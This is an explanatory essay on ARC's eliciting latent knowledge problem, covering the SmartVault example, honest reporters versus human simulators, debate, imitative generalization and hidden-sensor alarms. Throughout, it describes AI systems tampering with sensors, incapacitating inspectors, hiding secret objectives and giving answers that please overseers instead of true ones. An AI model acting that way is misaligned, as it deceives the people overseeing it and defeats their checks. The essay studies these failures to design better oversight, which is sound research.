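# Can Human Overseers Tell Whether an AI Reporter Is Honest?

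## Why an honest reporter and a human simulator look alike

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things people cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) named the problem and introduced its standard example in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make powerful AI systems do what people intend.

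An AI system that learns to answer questions from people's answers has reliable examples only where people know the truth. On those questions, an honest reporter, which says what it knows, gives the same answers as a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe. The two can disagree on other questions, and people may have no way to tell which one they have trained.

### The SmartVault

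ARC's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera, many other sensors, and many actuators (moving parts the system controls), which combine in ways too complicated for the owner to operate, so the owner has an AI system control them. The core of this system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate samples of predicted footage, and a second model learns to imitate their ratings. The system then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage this model rates highest.

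People in this arrangement rate only pictures of the diamond. A plan that keeps the diamond safe can therefore earn the same rating as a plan that lets a thief take it while the camera shows a convincing fake. When the ratings are equal, the search is no more likely to choose the safe plan. The other plan is tampering, which here means any action that makes the evidence look good whatever has really happened.

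The vault's owner could add more cameras, perhaps including some that watch each other. Christiano and colleagues favour independent sensors but don't want to depend on them, because a clever enough plan might defeat every sensor, and an owner who keeps adding sensors to guard against the vault's own security system is already in a bad position. Sending a person to look has the same problem. In the case that worries the researchers most, the system incapacitates the inspector and writes the inspection report itself.

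They propose asking the system instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts footage of an untouched diamond after a theft, its internal computation must represent the fact that the camera would stop showing the real room. A truthful answer to "Is the diamond in the room?" would let people reject the plan without understanding how the theft worked. The answer comes from the reporter, an extra output on the predictor that shares its internal computation and replies in ordinary language.

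### Two ways to answer one question

To compare possible reporters, ARC models the predictor's inner workings as a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for a variable and the arrows show which variables depend on which. A node might stand for something familiar, such as whether the diamond is in the room, or something obscure, such as the voltage on one wire. The predictor fixes the nodes it has been given, the early footage *v₁* and the actions *a*, then computes probabilities for the hidden nodes, *z*, and the later footage, *v₂*. People have their own Bayes net with more familiar nodes, *h*, including the location of the diamond.

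The honest reporter, which ARC calls the direct translator, uses a function *f* to translate the predictor's hidden nodes *z* into human terms *h*, so *h = f(z)*. Suppose the predictor has a node for every point in space that records what is there, while a person thinks in terms of "inside the SmartVault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The honest reporter searches the points for the diamond, then reports the human category that covers its location.

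The human simulator uses the person's Bayes net to compute what the person would conclude from the early footage, the actions and the predicted later footage, which is *P*(*h* | *v₁*, *a*, *v₂*). It does not use *z*. It reports what the person would believe, whereas the honest reporter reports what the person should believe.

*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve* explains that a human simulator may reason for itself, much as a person would, because that is easier than extracting the answer from the predictor. It need not want to please anyone, though its name can suggest that it does. The problem can arise without a reporter that sets out to deceive.

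In the first of two plans, a man walks towards the pedestal, the vault drops a steel shutter in front of him, and he leaves. Anyone watching can follow this. The honest reporter finds the diamond on its pedestal and answers yes. The human simulator reasons from the shutter, the man's retreat and the visible diamond, and also answers yes. If the man had pocketed the diamond in plain view, both would have answered no.

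The second plan consists of thousands of actuator movements in which no person can see a pattern. Partway through, a thief removes the diamond and the camera starts to receive a false picture. The honest reporter finds the diamond in the thief's bag and answers no. The human simulator has only the footage and the list of movements. Suppose a person thinks the chance of a theft hidden by perfect fake footage is one in a thousand. Such footage looks exactly like real footage, so watching it cannot raise that estimate. The simulated person remains 99.9 per cent sure that the diamond is there, so the human simulator answers yes.

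| Plan | What the camera shows | What happened | Honest reporter: "Is the diamond in the room?" | Human simulator: same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People can follow it | Diamond on pedestal | Diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| People cannot follow it | Diamond on pedestal | Thief has the diamond | **No** | **Yes** |

Questioning a human simulator doesn't help owners catch plans that would fool them. The reporter's answers won't expose these plans, so the search can select them as easily as before.

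### Training on the easy questions

The obvious first training method, which ARC calls the baseline, starts with a weak AI in control. Its plans are simple enough for people to understand what happens, and its attempts at tampering are clumsy and easy to see. People answer questions about these episodes, and the reporter trains on their answers in the hope that it will keep answering honestly when a stronger AI makes plans that nobody can follow. Christiano and colleagues found this hope plausible at first sight, because the predictor already models the situation and translating that model into answers may be the most natural way for the reporter to respond.

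The scoring, however, gives no support to the hope. Training adjusts a reporter to lower its loss, a number that measures how far its answers fall from the labels people gave. Suppose people label every training episode correctly. The honest reporter then matches every label, and so does the human simulator, and their losses are equal. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, works from the loss and so has no evidence in favour of either. More episodes of the same kind only add more cases on which the two agree. (Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, since the human simulator reproduces them and the honest reporter does not.)

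The same problem can arise outside the vault example. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) describe a model that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. The model is then given code with faults too subtle for the engineer to spot. The rules "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the training data equally well. Friedl and colleagues also prove a general result of this kind.

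Machine learning works even though countless rules fit any set of data. A reporter that tells the truth until 2022 and then says "banana" to everything would also pass the training, but Christiano and colleagues don't worry about it because the usual pressure towards simple solutions should eliminate it. The human simulator is a more serious concern because a person's judgement produced the labels, so a reporter that reproduces that judgement has learned something true about its data.

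With the losses tied, the outcome may depend on which reporter is simpler. The honest reporter needs a translation for each human concept, while the human simulator needs a complete model of how people reason. The honest reporter is probably simpler when the predictor's concepts are close to ours, but the translation gets longer as they diverge, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. For example, if the predictor represents a room in terms of low-level physics, reporting how many people are in it could require translating from fields to atoms, molecules, rigid bodies and finally people. ARC calls this gap between the AI's concepts and human ones an ontology mismatch. If the gap is wide enough, the human simulator becomes the simpler of the two, and a penalty on complexity favours the wrong reporter.

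Penalising slow reporters looks somewhat better, because the honest reporter can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, while the human simulator has to make its own. Christiano and colleagues found that this could still fail, because the inferences needed in training may be easy. They could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of questions would make human simulation too slow, and they left the idea open.

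### The builder and the breaker

ARC reached these conclusions by playing a game, usually on paper. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a possible world in which it might fail, specifying only the relevant details, such as how the predictor works and how people label the data. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can then attack the story by showing that it contradicts itself or that the training would favour the honest reporter after all. If the attack succeeds, the breaker needs a new story; otherwise, the builder needs a new method. The baseline method lost its first round when the breaker described a predictor and a person with different Bayes nets, and a bad reporter that used the person's.

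Most of the moves are informal. Christiano and colleagues compare this to mathematicians giving a proof in words when they expect they could write it out in full. Either player can demand more detail, and a counterexample doesn't count if it fails once the details are filled in.

The breaker's counterexample counts only if the reporter's answer is unambiguously wrong, the model understands the question, and the model knows that the answer is wrong. Stealing the diamond and leaving a fake meets this standard, but replacing its carbon atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the original diamond is still there. The breaker can have the thief use technology that people don't understand, but as Cotra explained in the discussion under the Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report*, people must be able to understand the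 outcome (the diamond is gone).

"Know" is the least precise word in these rules, and ARC admits that it has no formal definition. It relies instead on signs of knowledge. For instance, some feature of the model's computation should track the fact in question and improve the model's predictions. If a predictor forecasts the footage correctly *because* it has represented the fake diamond, few people would deny that it knows about the fake. Harder cases surely exist, but ARC argues that the definition can wait because every method so far has failed on easy ones.

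### Is the worst case the right standard?

Under these rules, one plausible counterexample, however unlikely, is enough to reject a proposal. ARC sets this strict standard mainly because a method that works on AI systems of roughly human ability might stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. Any method that depends on people outwitting the system has this weakness.

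The other reasons concern how research gets done. Christiano points out in *My research methodology* (2021) that thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in practice, so a theorist can test many ideas in the time it takes to run one experiment. The theorist can also use very simple cases, because a method meant to work in the worst case has to handle those too. Critics object that no real neural network will reason like a tidy Bayes net. Christiano agrees, but he doubts that a method that fails when a model's thinking is simple will succeed when it is complicated, since he has seen no proposal that works *because* the model is messy.

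In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris identifies a gap in this kind of argument. Assuming the worst case makes sense when something is searching for it. A misaligned AI searches for plans that its overseers will miss, so even a few such plans are enough to do the damage. Gradient descent isn't searching for bad models, so even if some could survive training, Shlegeris argues, what matters is how common they are.

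The SmartVault contains both situations. The search over plans works against the owner and will exploit a reporter that people can fool. But the training run that produced the reporter had no such tendency, and ARC's counterexamples show only that it *could* have produced a human simulator, not how likely that was. If honest reporters made up nine-tenths of what training tends to find, the baseline would fail ARC's test and still work most of the time. Shlegeris accepts a different defence of worst-case assumptions, drawn from cryptography. Cryptographers assume that someone reads every message, although usually nobody does, because a scheme that survives that assumption also works in easier conditions. It seems best to read ARC's standard in the same way, as a rule for choosing what to work on rather than a forecast. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* acknowledges that such failures "may or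 may not come up in practice".

Experiments give some support to the view that honesty carries over to new situations. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a school-level factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether its answer was right. They then gave the model long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only one airline's flights even though they cost much more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. The training had not mentioned secret objectives, but the retrained model reliably admitted to them when questioned, while the original model denied having any. The retrained model's answers separated runs with a secret objective from runs without one at an F1 score of 0.98, against 0 for the original. (F1 combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flagged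 cases that were real; 1 is perfect.)

Honesty generalised a long way from trivia questions here. But the secret was written in plain English in the model's instructions, so the model had nothing to translate. The result bears on whether a model will admit something it could easily put into words. It bears much less on the vault, where the knowledge may exist only in a form that no person would recognise.

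Evidence about learning from flawed teachers is more mixed. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) note that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its errors, perhaps because the intended rule is simpler than the rule plus the errors. They are less likely to correct systematic errors. A human simulator's errors would be highly systematic because they would all come from the overseer's single, coherent picture of the world.

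ARC's advice for an emergency is less strict than its research standard. If they faced a powerful AI with little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters by different methods and reject any plan if even one reporter said it involved tampering. They thought such measures would plausibly work in practice in straightforward cases, but they were pessimistic about models large enough to run their own goal-directed searches.

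### The odds and the contest

When the report appeared, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK exists at perhaps 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25 per cent. His co-authors held different views. Earlier in 2021 he had put the chance of reaching the wider goal, an alignment method with no plausible story of serious failure, at 25 to 50 per cent, and he said his optimism rested largely on intuition. He also thought there was about an even chance that theory would produce no big insights and researchers would have to rely entirely on experiments.

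ARC then invited the public to play the builder. It offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that survived every counterexample it had published, so an entrant could win without solving ELK by forcing the breaker to find a new counterexample. The contest ran through January and February 2022 and drew 197 proposals. According to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, 32 won prizes and another 24 received honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No prize exceeded $20,000. The judges were surprised by the quality of the entries and by how often entrants arrived at ideas ARC had already considered. They published the main families of proposals with a counterexample to each.

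In the contest rules, ARC said it suspected that better training data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to examine the reporter's internal structure as well as its answers. If it was wrong, it thought the most likely exception was a test that made dishonesty too hard to compute, probably with AI helping the human questioner or checking the reporter's answers against each other.

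## A human operator who tries to fool a human observer

ARC's doubts about better training data come from three attempts to construct it. The baseline method fails because every label records what a person concluded from the footage, so a reporter that copies people's conclusions matches every label. To penalise this copying, Christiano and colleagues needed episodes in which the footage misleads people but someone still knows what happened.

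The first proposal is to create these episodes on purpose. A trusted person, the operator, runs the vault by hand and tries to deceive a second person, the observer, who sees the footage and the list of actions. Suppose the operator hacks the camera and takes the diamond. The observer sees a diamond on its pedestal and believes it is there, but the operator knows it is gone and labels the diamond as missing. The reporter has to match the operator's label, so a reporter that simulates the observer gives the wrong answer.

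A human operator can fool an observer who is just as clever. The operator starts with a goal, looks for an idea that would achieve it, and chooses actions to suit the idea. The observer sees only the actions and has to guess the idea behind them, which can be far harder. For example, a person can write and encrypt a sentence in a moment, but an identical person who saw only the encrypted version would need an astronomically long time to recover the sentence.

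### A hundred ways into the camera

ARC's main example uses software vulnerabilities. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 flaws that a person could think of if they looked. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around number 9. The observer thinks of numbers 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that the operator exploited any of them, and concludes that the camera is working. The observer may have checked all three perfectly, but never thought of number 9.

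A reporter that simulates this observer also misses number 9 and answers that the diamond is in the room. The honest reporter answers that it is gone, provided the predictor has inferred what the operator did, so the training data favours honesty for the first time.

The following arithmetic is an illustration and not part of ARC's example. If the observer checks *k* of the 100 flaws, chosen at random, and always recognises the one the operator used when it is among them, the observer misses it with probability 1 − *k*/100. Now suppose there is also a 101st flaw that no person can conceive of.

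| Flaws the observer checks | Chance of missing the flaw the operator used | Chance of missing the 101st flaw, if an AI uses it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 100% |
| 90 | 10% | 100% |
| 100 | 0% | 100% |

More checking eventually removes the operator's advantage, but it never addresses the 101st flaw. The operator cannot deliberately use that flaw either, so it never appears in a correctly labeled test episode.

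The proposal requires the operator to be honest and to label every episode correctly. ARC also assumes that everyone has the same Bayes net. This assumption matters less, because if people know different things, the owner can collect labels from many operators, each for the tricks they understand. A larger group might know of 150 flaws instead of 100, but there could still be another that none of them knows about.

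### A reporter that thinks of everything people can

The breaker replies with a more diligent human simulator. This reporter simulates an observer who systematically checks all 100 flaws, rather than one who thinks of only three. When it reaches number 9, it finds that the actions fit that flaw, and it reports the theft. The operator's trick was hard to guess, but it used only human ideas, so the observer would have understood it if the operator had explained it.

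This reporter uses the human Bayes net to work out what a person's own concepts and beliefs imply about the footage and the actions, including implications the person would never get round to considering. Doing this perfectly would take an impossible amount of computation, so the breaker settles for a reporter that makes the best inferences it can.

The operator's labels no longer separate the two reporters, even though the bad one is imperfect and will miss some tricks. The honest reporter can pass on only what the predictor knows, so if a trick fooled the predictor, the honest reporter gets the answer wrong too. If the predictor detected the trick, for instance by forecasting an untouched diamond on screen at a moment when a working camera would have shown the theft, then the AI was capable of finding the flaw the operator exploited. Christiano and colleagues argue that the bad reporter,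 using the best inference available to it, would also find that flaw, so both reporters would answer correctly.

The second half of this argument is less secure. The bad reporter has to search through human ideas for itself, and it might run out of time on episodes that the predictor had solved. ARC acknowledges this complication, which also made a penalty on slow reporters look promising.

If the bad reporter survives training, it fails when the AI takes over the vault and uses something outside the human Bayes net. ARC imagines an attack that exploits an undiscovered physical fact about transistors to corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous to people. The honest reporter says the camera is no longer showing the room. The bad reporter tries every explanation a person could understand, finds that none of them involves tampering, and says the diamond is safe.

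According to ARC, a human operator could have come upon this attack only by chance. A reporter that predicts the operator's answers might therefore simulate someone who stumbled into the attack and was as surprised as the observer. One might object that an operator always knows what the plan was for, so the reporter should infer that such an elaborate series of actions had a purpose. Christiano and colleagues concede that chance isn't really the most likely explanation of the actions, but they still think a model could easily generalise in this way, because nothing so improbable occurred in training. They add that the most likely explanation might be worse, for example that someone has assassinated the operator and a more intelligent AI is making the decisions.

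### Giving the operator AI assistants

If the problem is that the AI knows things people don't, the builder can try to teach people those things. ARC's second proposal uses AI assistants to speed up what ARC calls "doing science", meaning all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading books to running experiments. A better-informed operator can then plan attacks that no unaided person would think of, perhaps including the one with the transistors. A reporter that used only the old human concepts would mislabel these attacks, however carefully it reasoned.

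The assistants might be untrustworthy too. Several proposals try to deal with this by training AI systems only on tasks that people can keep breaking into smaller tasks until a person can evaluate each of the smallest ones. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person judges. In iterated amplification, a person answers hard questions by delegating the parts to AI assistants, and the next generation of assistants learns from the results.

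ARC grants the builder that all of this works, and that the training produces assistants which do science well and describe their results as honestly as they can within the time and resources they have. This is very generous, because researchers already knew of a serious weakness in debate called the obfuscated arguments problem. When a debate keeps splitting a claim into smaller claims, a dishonest debater can break an easy question into very hard pieces. The honest opponent may know that there is a mistake somewhere but have no practical way to find it. This problem appeared without prompting in early experiments.

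*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to make this trick less useful. One AI, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, only gives each claim a probability of being true. To win, the prover must pick a claim and show that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the prover has hidden a mistake so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give all the claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any of them is unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using roughly as much computation as the prover.

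With this method, some sound arguments lose. An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can find a "stable" way to divide the argument, one in which small changes to the probabilities of the pieces don't overturn the conclusion. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects by changing the definition of stability. A careful owner could accept the restriction, since the method rejects arguments it cannot verify. But an operator who relied on such debates would learn fewer of the AI's true discoveries than ARC's assumption allows.

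Debate also takes human judgement as its standard of truth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues model a person mathematically as an "oracle" that answers yes or no to small questions. Their results cover problems where the right answer, whichever it is, has a proof that someone could check in a limited number of steps with the oracle's help. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that such analyses treat human judgements as *defining* what is correct. The guarantees don't cover an attack that nobody could explain in steps small enough for a person to judge, or one that would take far too many such steps to explain.

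*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) identifies another gap. Even when a debate reaches the right verdict using only accurate statements, that does not determine what else the transcript conveys to the judge. The choice of which truths to mention and how to frame them can influence how a person interprets the evidence. This matters for an operator, who needs an accurate understanding of the vault as well as a correct verdict on one question.

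ARC's own counterexample does not depend on any of these problems, and it would hold no matter how much AI help improved human judges in experiments. It is that training assistants to explain everything the predictor knows may take far more computation than training the predictor did. Gradient descent gave the predictor its knowledge by adjusting the network in whatever way improved its predictions, while science adds to human knowledge through changes that people understand. There is no obvious reason why the two should take the same effort to acquire the same knowledge.

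Christiano and colleagues illustrate the difference with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They compare the cost of training a more powerful successor with that of training a model that can explain *why* a particular protein folds as it does, and find it very plausible that the explanatory model would cost significantly more. The most effective approach in biology might one day be to train large networks that predict well, with no guarantee that anyone understands them.

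ARC wants a method that needs only a little more computation than building the dangerous system, because otherwise someone in a hurry will build the dangerous one. This limits how far the assistants can extend human understanding. The breaker's new reporter makes the best inferences it can within the best human understanding achievable under that limit. It catches every attack the assisted operator can devise, but does not report attacks that use the rest of the predictor's knowledge.

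The breaker has shown only that nobody has ruled out such a gap, not that one exists in any real system. ARC says a builder could win the round by arguing that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, but it doesn't see how to make that argument. The possibility of a gap is therefore enough for the worst-case game. It is weaker as a prediction, since explanations may be easy to produce in some subjects and hard in others. ARC still takes the point seriously as a limit on AI-assisted oversight. Christiano had spent some time looking for flaws in debate and amplification, and he came to think that the most severe difficulties were those that remain even when these methods work.

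### Adopting the model that predicts best

Imitative generalization, ARC's third proposal, is based on the idea that if gradient descent learns faster than science, perhaps people should use it to improve their own picture of the world. The method starts with a large space of changes to the human Bayes net. It trains a model to predict how a person with AI assistants would forecast events after accepting each change. It then searches for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that people find implausible.

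In the notation of the vault, where *v₁* is the early footage, *a* the actions and *v₂* the later footage, the search looks for the change *c* that maximises

log *P*(*c*) + Σ log *P*(*v₂* | *v₁*, *a*, *c*).

The first term measures how plausible people find the change. The second adds up, over all the recorded episodes, how well people who had adopted the change would have predicted the later footage. A plausible change scores badly on the second term if it doesn't help people predict the footage, and an absurd one scores badly on the first even if it happens to fit the recordings.

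The operator adopts the winning change, runs the vault with it, and labels the results with help from AI assistants, because the change could be too large for one person to understand. If everything goes well, people gain the best understanding that can be found within the computing budget, even if science could not find it within that budget. The labels then expose the previous bad reporter, which was limited to what assisted science could teach. ARC considers imitative generalization even more speculative than debate and again assumes in the builder's favour that people can overcome the technical difficulties.

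The builder hopes for a change that adds to what people know without altering their familiar concepts. For example, people would learn how transistors behave but still think about diamonds and robbers as before. But the search selects for good predictions, and the model that predicts best might lack the concepts "diamond" and "robber". An operator who adopted it could predict the footage very well and have no idea how to answer the question about the diamond. The operator could confidently give only labels that describe the footage itself. If the new model kept a node called "diamond" but changed what the node stood for, the result would be as bad or worse, since the operator might not notice.

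### When the concepts do not line up

This is the same ontology mismatch that made translation so long in the case of low-level physics. ARC works through a small, exact example using John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A live cell survives to the next step if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells die or stay dead.

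Suppose people live in this world and can see only the number of live cells in each large block of the grid. They have noticed recurring objects, including one they call D, which has a size of five and moves diagonally. They can ask where the D at position (4, 10) will be four steps later, and they expect the answer (5, 11). The predictor doesn't use the concept of a D. It goes through every possible history of the individual cells, discards those that conflict with the observations, and assigns probabilities to the rest.

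Translation is possible here because a D corresponds to a precise pattern of live cells. The honest reporter calculates the probability that a D is at some position by adding up the probabilities of all the histories in which that pattern occurs there. The human simulator uses only the block counts from each history to work out which objects a person would infer, so it makes the same mistakes that people do.

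Someone who knew which pattern was a D could easily check the honest reporter. ARC hopes the same might be true of larger mismatches. It imagines that aliens who are simulating our universe give us the code that runs it and a display in which we can watch ourselves walking about. Working out the universe's rules from the inside might have taken tens of thousands of years. With the code, people might match its parts to everyday things in just a few years, and the right match might "click into place" once someone found it.

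But hoping that people would recognise the right match isn't a training method. ARC wants to be able to say *how* they would recognise it, for any model the breaker might propose. Without that, the builder still faces the original problem. People and their assistants have a model that makes excellent predictions, and they want to know what it implies about the diamond. They can label some easy cases and search for a reporter that fits those labels, but the search may give them a human simulator.

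We can only guess how likely a severe mismatch is. In the best-known kind, people think about solid objects and the AI thinks about fundamental physics. Christiano and colleagues find this a helpful example but don't expect it to be the real problem. If it did arise, they think science might well keep up with gradient descent, and the right translation would probably be fairly easy to identify. That also weakens the transistor attack, which sounds like something good assistants could explain. The AI might instead use concepts at a higher level than ours, predicting society from principles about how ideas spread that never refer to any individual's beliefs.

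The most worrying case in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) is a network that might predict well by combining many correlations and rules of thumb that people would not recognise as concepts at all. The report points out that researchers could make sense of parts of the computation in large language models, but that a lot of it made no sense to them. It also describes as plausible that these models think mostly in human concepts that researchers had yet to locate. Matching the network's concepts to people's might, according to the report, be 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK, or 5 per cent.

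### What the operator can catch in practice

The operator provides a useful test of a reporter's honesty, but not a guarantee. The episodes catch reporters that copy what an ordinary observer would say, which is probably the easiest kind of human simulator to learn from ordinary labels. With AI assistants, they also catch reporters that reason well but know only what unaided people know. A dishonest reporter that still passes must search through everything the operator could have thought of, so any pressure to save computation favours honesty, although nobody has shown that this pressure is strong enough.

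Christiano and colleagues include the method in their plan for an emergency. They would push debate and amplification as far as possible to improve people's understanding, and combine them with episodes designed to be tricky, which they thought "may have a good chance of catching many bad reporters". The best episodes would be very hard to work out from the footage but easy for someone who knew what had happened. They had no set procedure for producing such episodes and would have relied on highly skilled people to invent each one. They also wanted to withhold some data from the predictor so that it couldn't reliably infer what the human evaluators were capable of.

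It matters whether the operator's episodes are used to train the reporter or to test it. A reporter trained on them may learn to simulate a more thorough observer. With more time, ARC would also have trained reporters on weaker data and tested them against overseers not seen in training. If a reporter repeats the observer's mistakes in such a test even though the predictor had the correct information, the owner has good reason to reject it. A perfect score is harder to interpret, because the honest reporter and the most thorough human simulator would both get one.

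The test is most useful to people who expect to stop at moderately capable AI. ARC describes a common hope that developers can get by with systems weak enough for people to supervise through debate and similar methods, then use those systems to find a safer way forward. A well-equipped human operator might be able to devise every attack that such systems could, and then a reporter that knew everything people could know would be adequate. For more capable systems, the owner could keep bringing in stronger graders, as in proposals for a ladder of overseers, but each grader can devise only the attacks it understands.

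Trying actions at random wouldn't greatly expand the range of attacks the operator could label correctly. In principle, a lucky sequence could set off the transistor attack in the middle of a test. But the camera would still show a diamond, and the operator, unaware that anything had happened to it, would label the episode "safe". An honest reporter would then be penalized for disagreeing. To use such an episode, the owner would need a way to find out what had happened that didn't depend on anyone having planned it.

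## Hidden sensors and follow-up experiments

An extra sensor might reveal that the camera has been corrupted. Suppose the owner puts a microphone in the vault and never asks the predictor what it will record. A lucky sequence of actions corrupts the camera but leaves the microphone working, so the person labelling the episode hears footsteps while the screen shows an empty room. They know something is wrong, even though nobody planned the attack or understands it.

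The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* restates several suggestions of this kind from four other researchers and describes at least one way each suggestion could fail.

### Sensors kept back from the predictor

In the simplest version, the predictor forecasts one set of sensors, and the people labeling the episodes also see a second, held-out set. A reporter that simulates someone watching only the main camera reports that the diamond is safe. A person who heard footsteps through a held-out sensor labels it gone, so the reporter's answer counts as wrong in training. Unlike the human operator's test, this can catch an attack that no person could have thought of, as long as the attack doesn't tamper with every sensor.

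ARC's counterexample is a reporter that predicts the readings of all the sensors and then what a person would conclude from them. It predicts the footsteps and answers correctly. When a later plan fools the microphone as well, it says the diamond is safe. ARC thinks this doesn't have to take much more computation than simulating a person with one camera. The AI might notice the extra sensors, or guess where they are from what it knows of the owner's past actions. Its guesses don't have to be exact, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and imagine giving the result to a person.

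An owner could try to remove the clues by installing the microphone only after collecting the training data and by keeping the purchase records away from the AI. That hides one microphone, but hiding the fact that people own microphones is much harder when the model knows enough about the world to run the vault.

Some entrants in ARC's contest suggested hiding evidence from the model instead, by deleting random parts of its input. A human simulator would then have to guess whether the missing part contained a clue that revealed the theft. ARC replied that the simulator could give the best answer available under that uncertainty. It could also assume that the person had seen enough to be confident, because otherwise the episode would not be in the training data. Incomplete footage makes reasoning harder for any model that has to work from it.

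### The hidden sensor as an alarm

*Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, a forum post, calls it "pretty hopeless" to train an honest reporter with held-out data, and uses the data to check plans directly. The predictor learns to forecast every sensor, but the search over plans uses only the visible ones. In the vault's notation, it looks for the actions *a* that maximise

E[*u*(*v₂*) | *v₁*, *a*],

where *u* is the rating of the later visible footage. The hidden readings appear nowhere in this formula. A plan that fools only the visible camera therefore scores the same as one that fools everything. If fooling the hidden sensors takes any resources that could make the visible deception more reliable, the search will leave the hidden sensors alone. The owner then compares the two forecasts. Two identical cameras side by side should agree to within about a pixel, so a larger difference suggests that the predictor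 expects tampering.

This version avoids ARC's counterexample because it has no reporter that could learn to copy people's conclusions. The predictor can model the hidden sensors without causing a problem, and it must do so to forecast their readings. An owner who has a reporter can also use the alarm to test it. If the reporter says the diamond is safe when the forecasts disagree, it has probably failed.

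A plan that fools the visible sensors can also fool the hidden ones by accident. In the discussion under *Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, one commenter imagined a screen placed well away from two neighbouring cameras. The plan needed to fool only one of them, but the screen fools both. Another commenter expected the problem to get worse as the owner added visible sensors. If only one camera is visible, interfering with that camera is enough, but if there is a grid of cameras and only a few are hidden, the easiest plan may be one that fools them all, such as leaving a counterfeit diamond on the pedestal.

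Some made-up numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each camera hack works 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, while a counterfeit diamond fools every camera 90 per cent of the time. Hacking ten visible cameras succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4 per cent, so the search hacks the cameras, and the hidden one still shows the theft. With eleven visible cameras, the figure falls to 89.5 per cent, so the search switches to the counterfeit, which also fools the hidden camera when it works. Adding the eleventh camera therefore lowers the chance of fooling the visible cameras from 90.4 to 90 per cent, but the hidden camera no longer exposes the deception.

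The commenter proposed hiding a whole *kind* of measurement, chosen so that fooling the visible sensors doesn't help fool it. A fake that looks right on any number of cameras might still conduct heat like glass. This seems right, and it suggests that one hidden sensor of an unusual type is more useful than several hidden cameras.

There is also a limit on how often the owner can use the alarm. A commenter pointed out that if the owner adjusts the design each time the alarm goes off, the process starts to select for systems that don't set it off. On this view, the owner can use the method only once to find out that they have failed, and the post's author agreed. Someone else thought "once" was too strict, particularly if the owner responds by trying a completely different approach. Repeated failures don't by themselves make the alarm useless. If honest systems are ten times as common as systems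 that fool every sensor, then a system that passes is honest ten times in eleven, however many failures came before it. But each failure is evidence that this kind of training tends to produce tampering, which suggests the ten-to-one estimate is too high. The first commenter accepted this reasoning but still worried that a safety team planning to use the alarm several times would end up fooling itself.

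A thief may want to fool the owner as well as the visible camera, and *Some Hacky ELK Ideas* considers how much the thief would need to know. If the real diamond has a tiny flaw that the thief hasn't noticed, the fake image will lack it, and the owner can spot the difference by comparing the image with earlier footage. That fails if the fake was in place before the first recording. A thief who can run the AI system can look at its prediction and then do something else, in which case there may be no solution even in principle. In the hardest remaining case, the thief uses the real diamond to produce perfect fake readings. The predictor would then forecast the same footage with or without a theft, so it might never compute whether one had happened, and an honest reporter would have nothing to report about it.

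### Readings from sensors nobody built

Hidden sensors work only if the owner chose the right ones. The next proposal aims to avoid this problem with a model, which ARC calls Predict+, that predicts a sensor's readings from a description of the sensor. The owner trains it using real sensors of random types installed in random places. Afterwards, people can ask what a camera behind the pedestal or a microphone in the ceiling would have recorded, and study predicted readings from hundreds of devices that were never in the vault. A reporter that simulated someone with only the installed sensors would miss whatever these extra readings revealed.

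However, every description in the training data belonged to a real sensor. If the model can tell which sensors exist and someone describes one that doesn't, the intended answer is what that sensor would have shown. The model may instead conclude that something odd is going on and predict what the data would contain given that someone had described a non-existent sensor. ARC finds it quite plausible that this would be the most natural behaviour for a model that understands the world well, since nothing in training required it to reason about a situation it knew to be false. Forcing the model to believe the sensor exists might be no better, because it could make some very strange predictions if it had to reconcile that belief with strong evidence against it. Both problems get worse for devices that people couldn't possibly have built.

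If the owner trained on imaginary readings, the model could learn to predict what the person inventing them would write, which is human simulation again.

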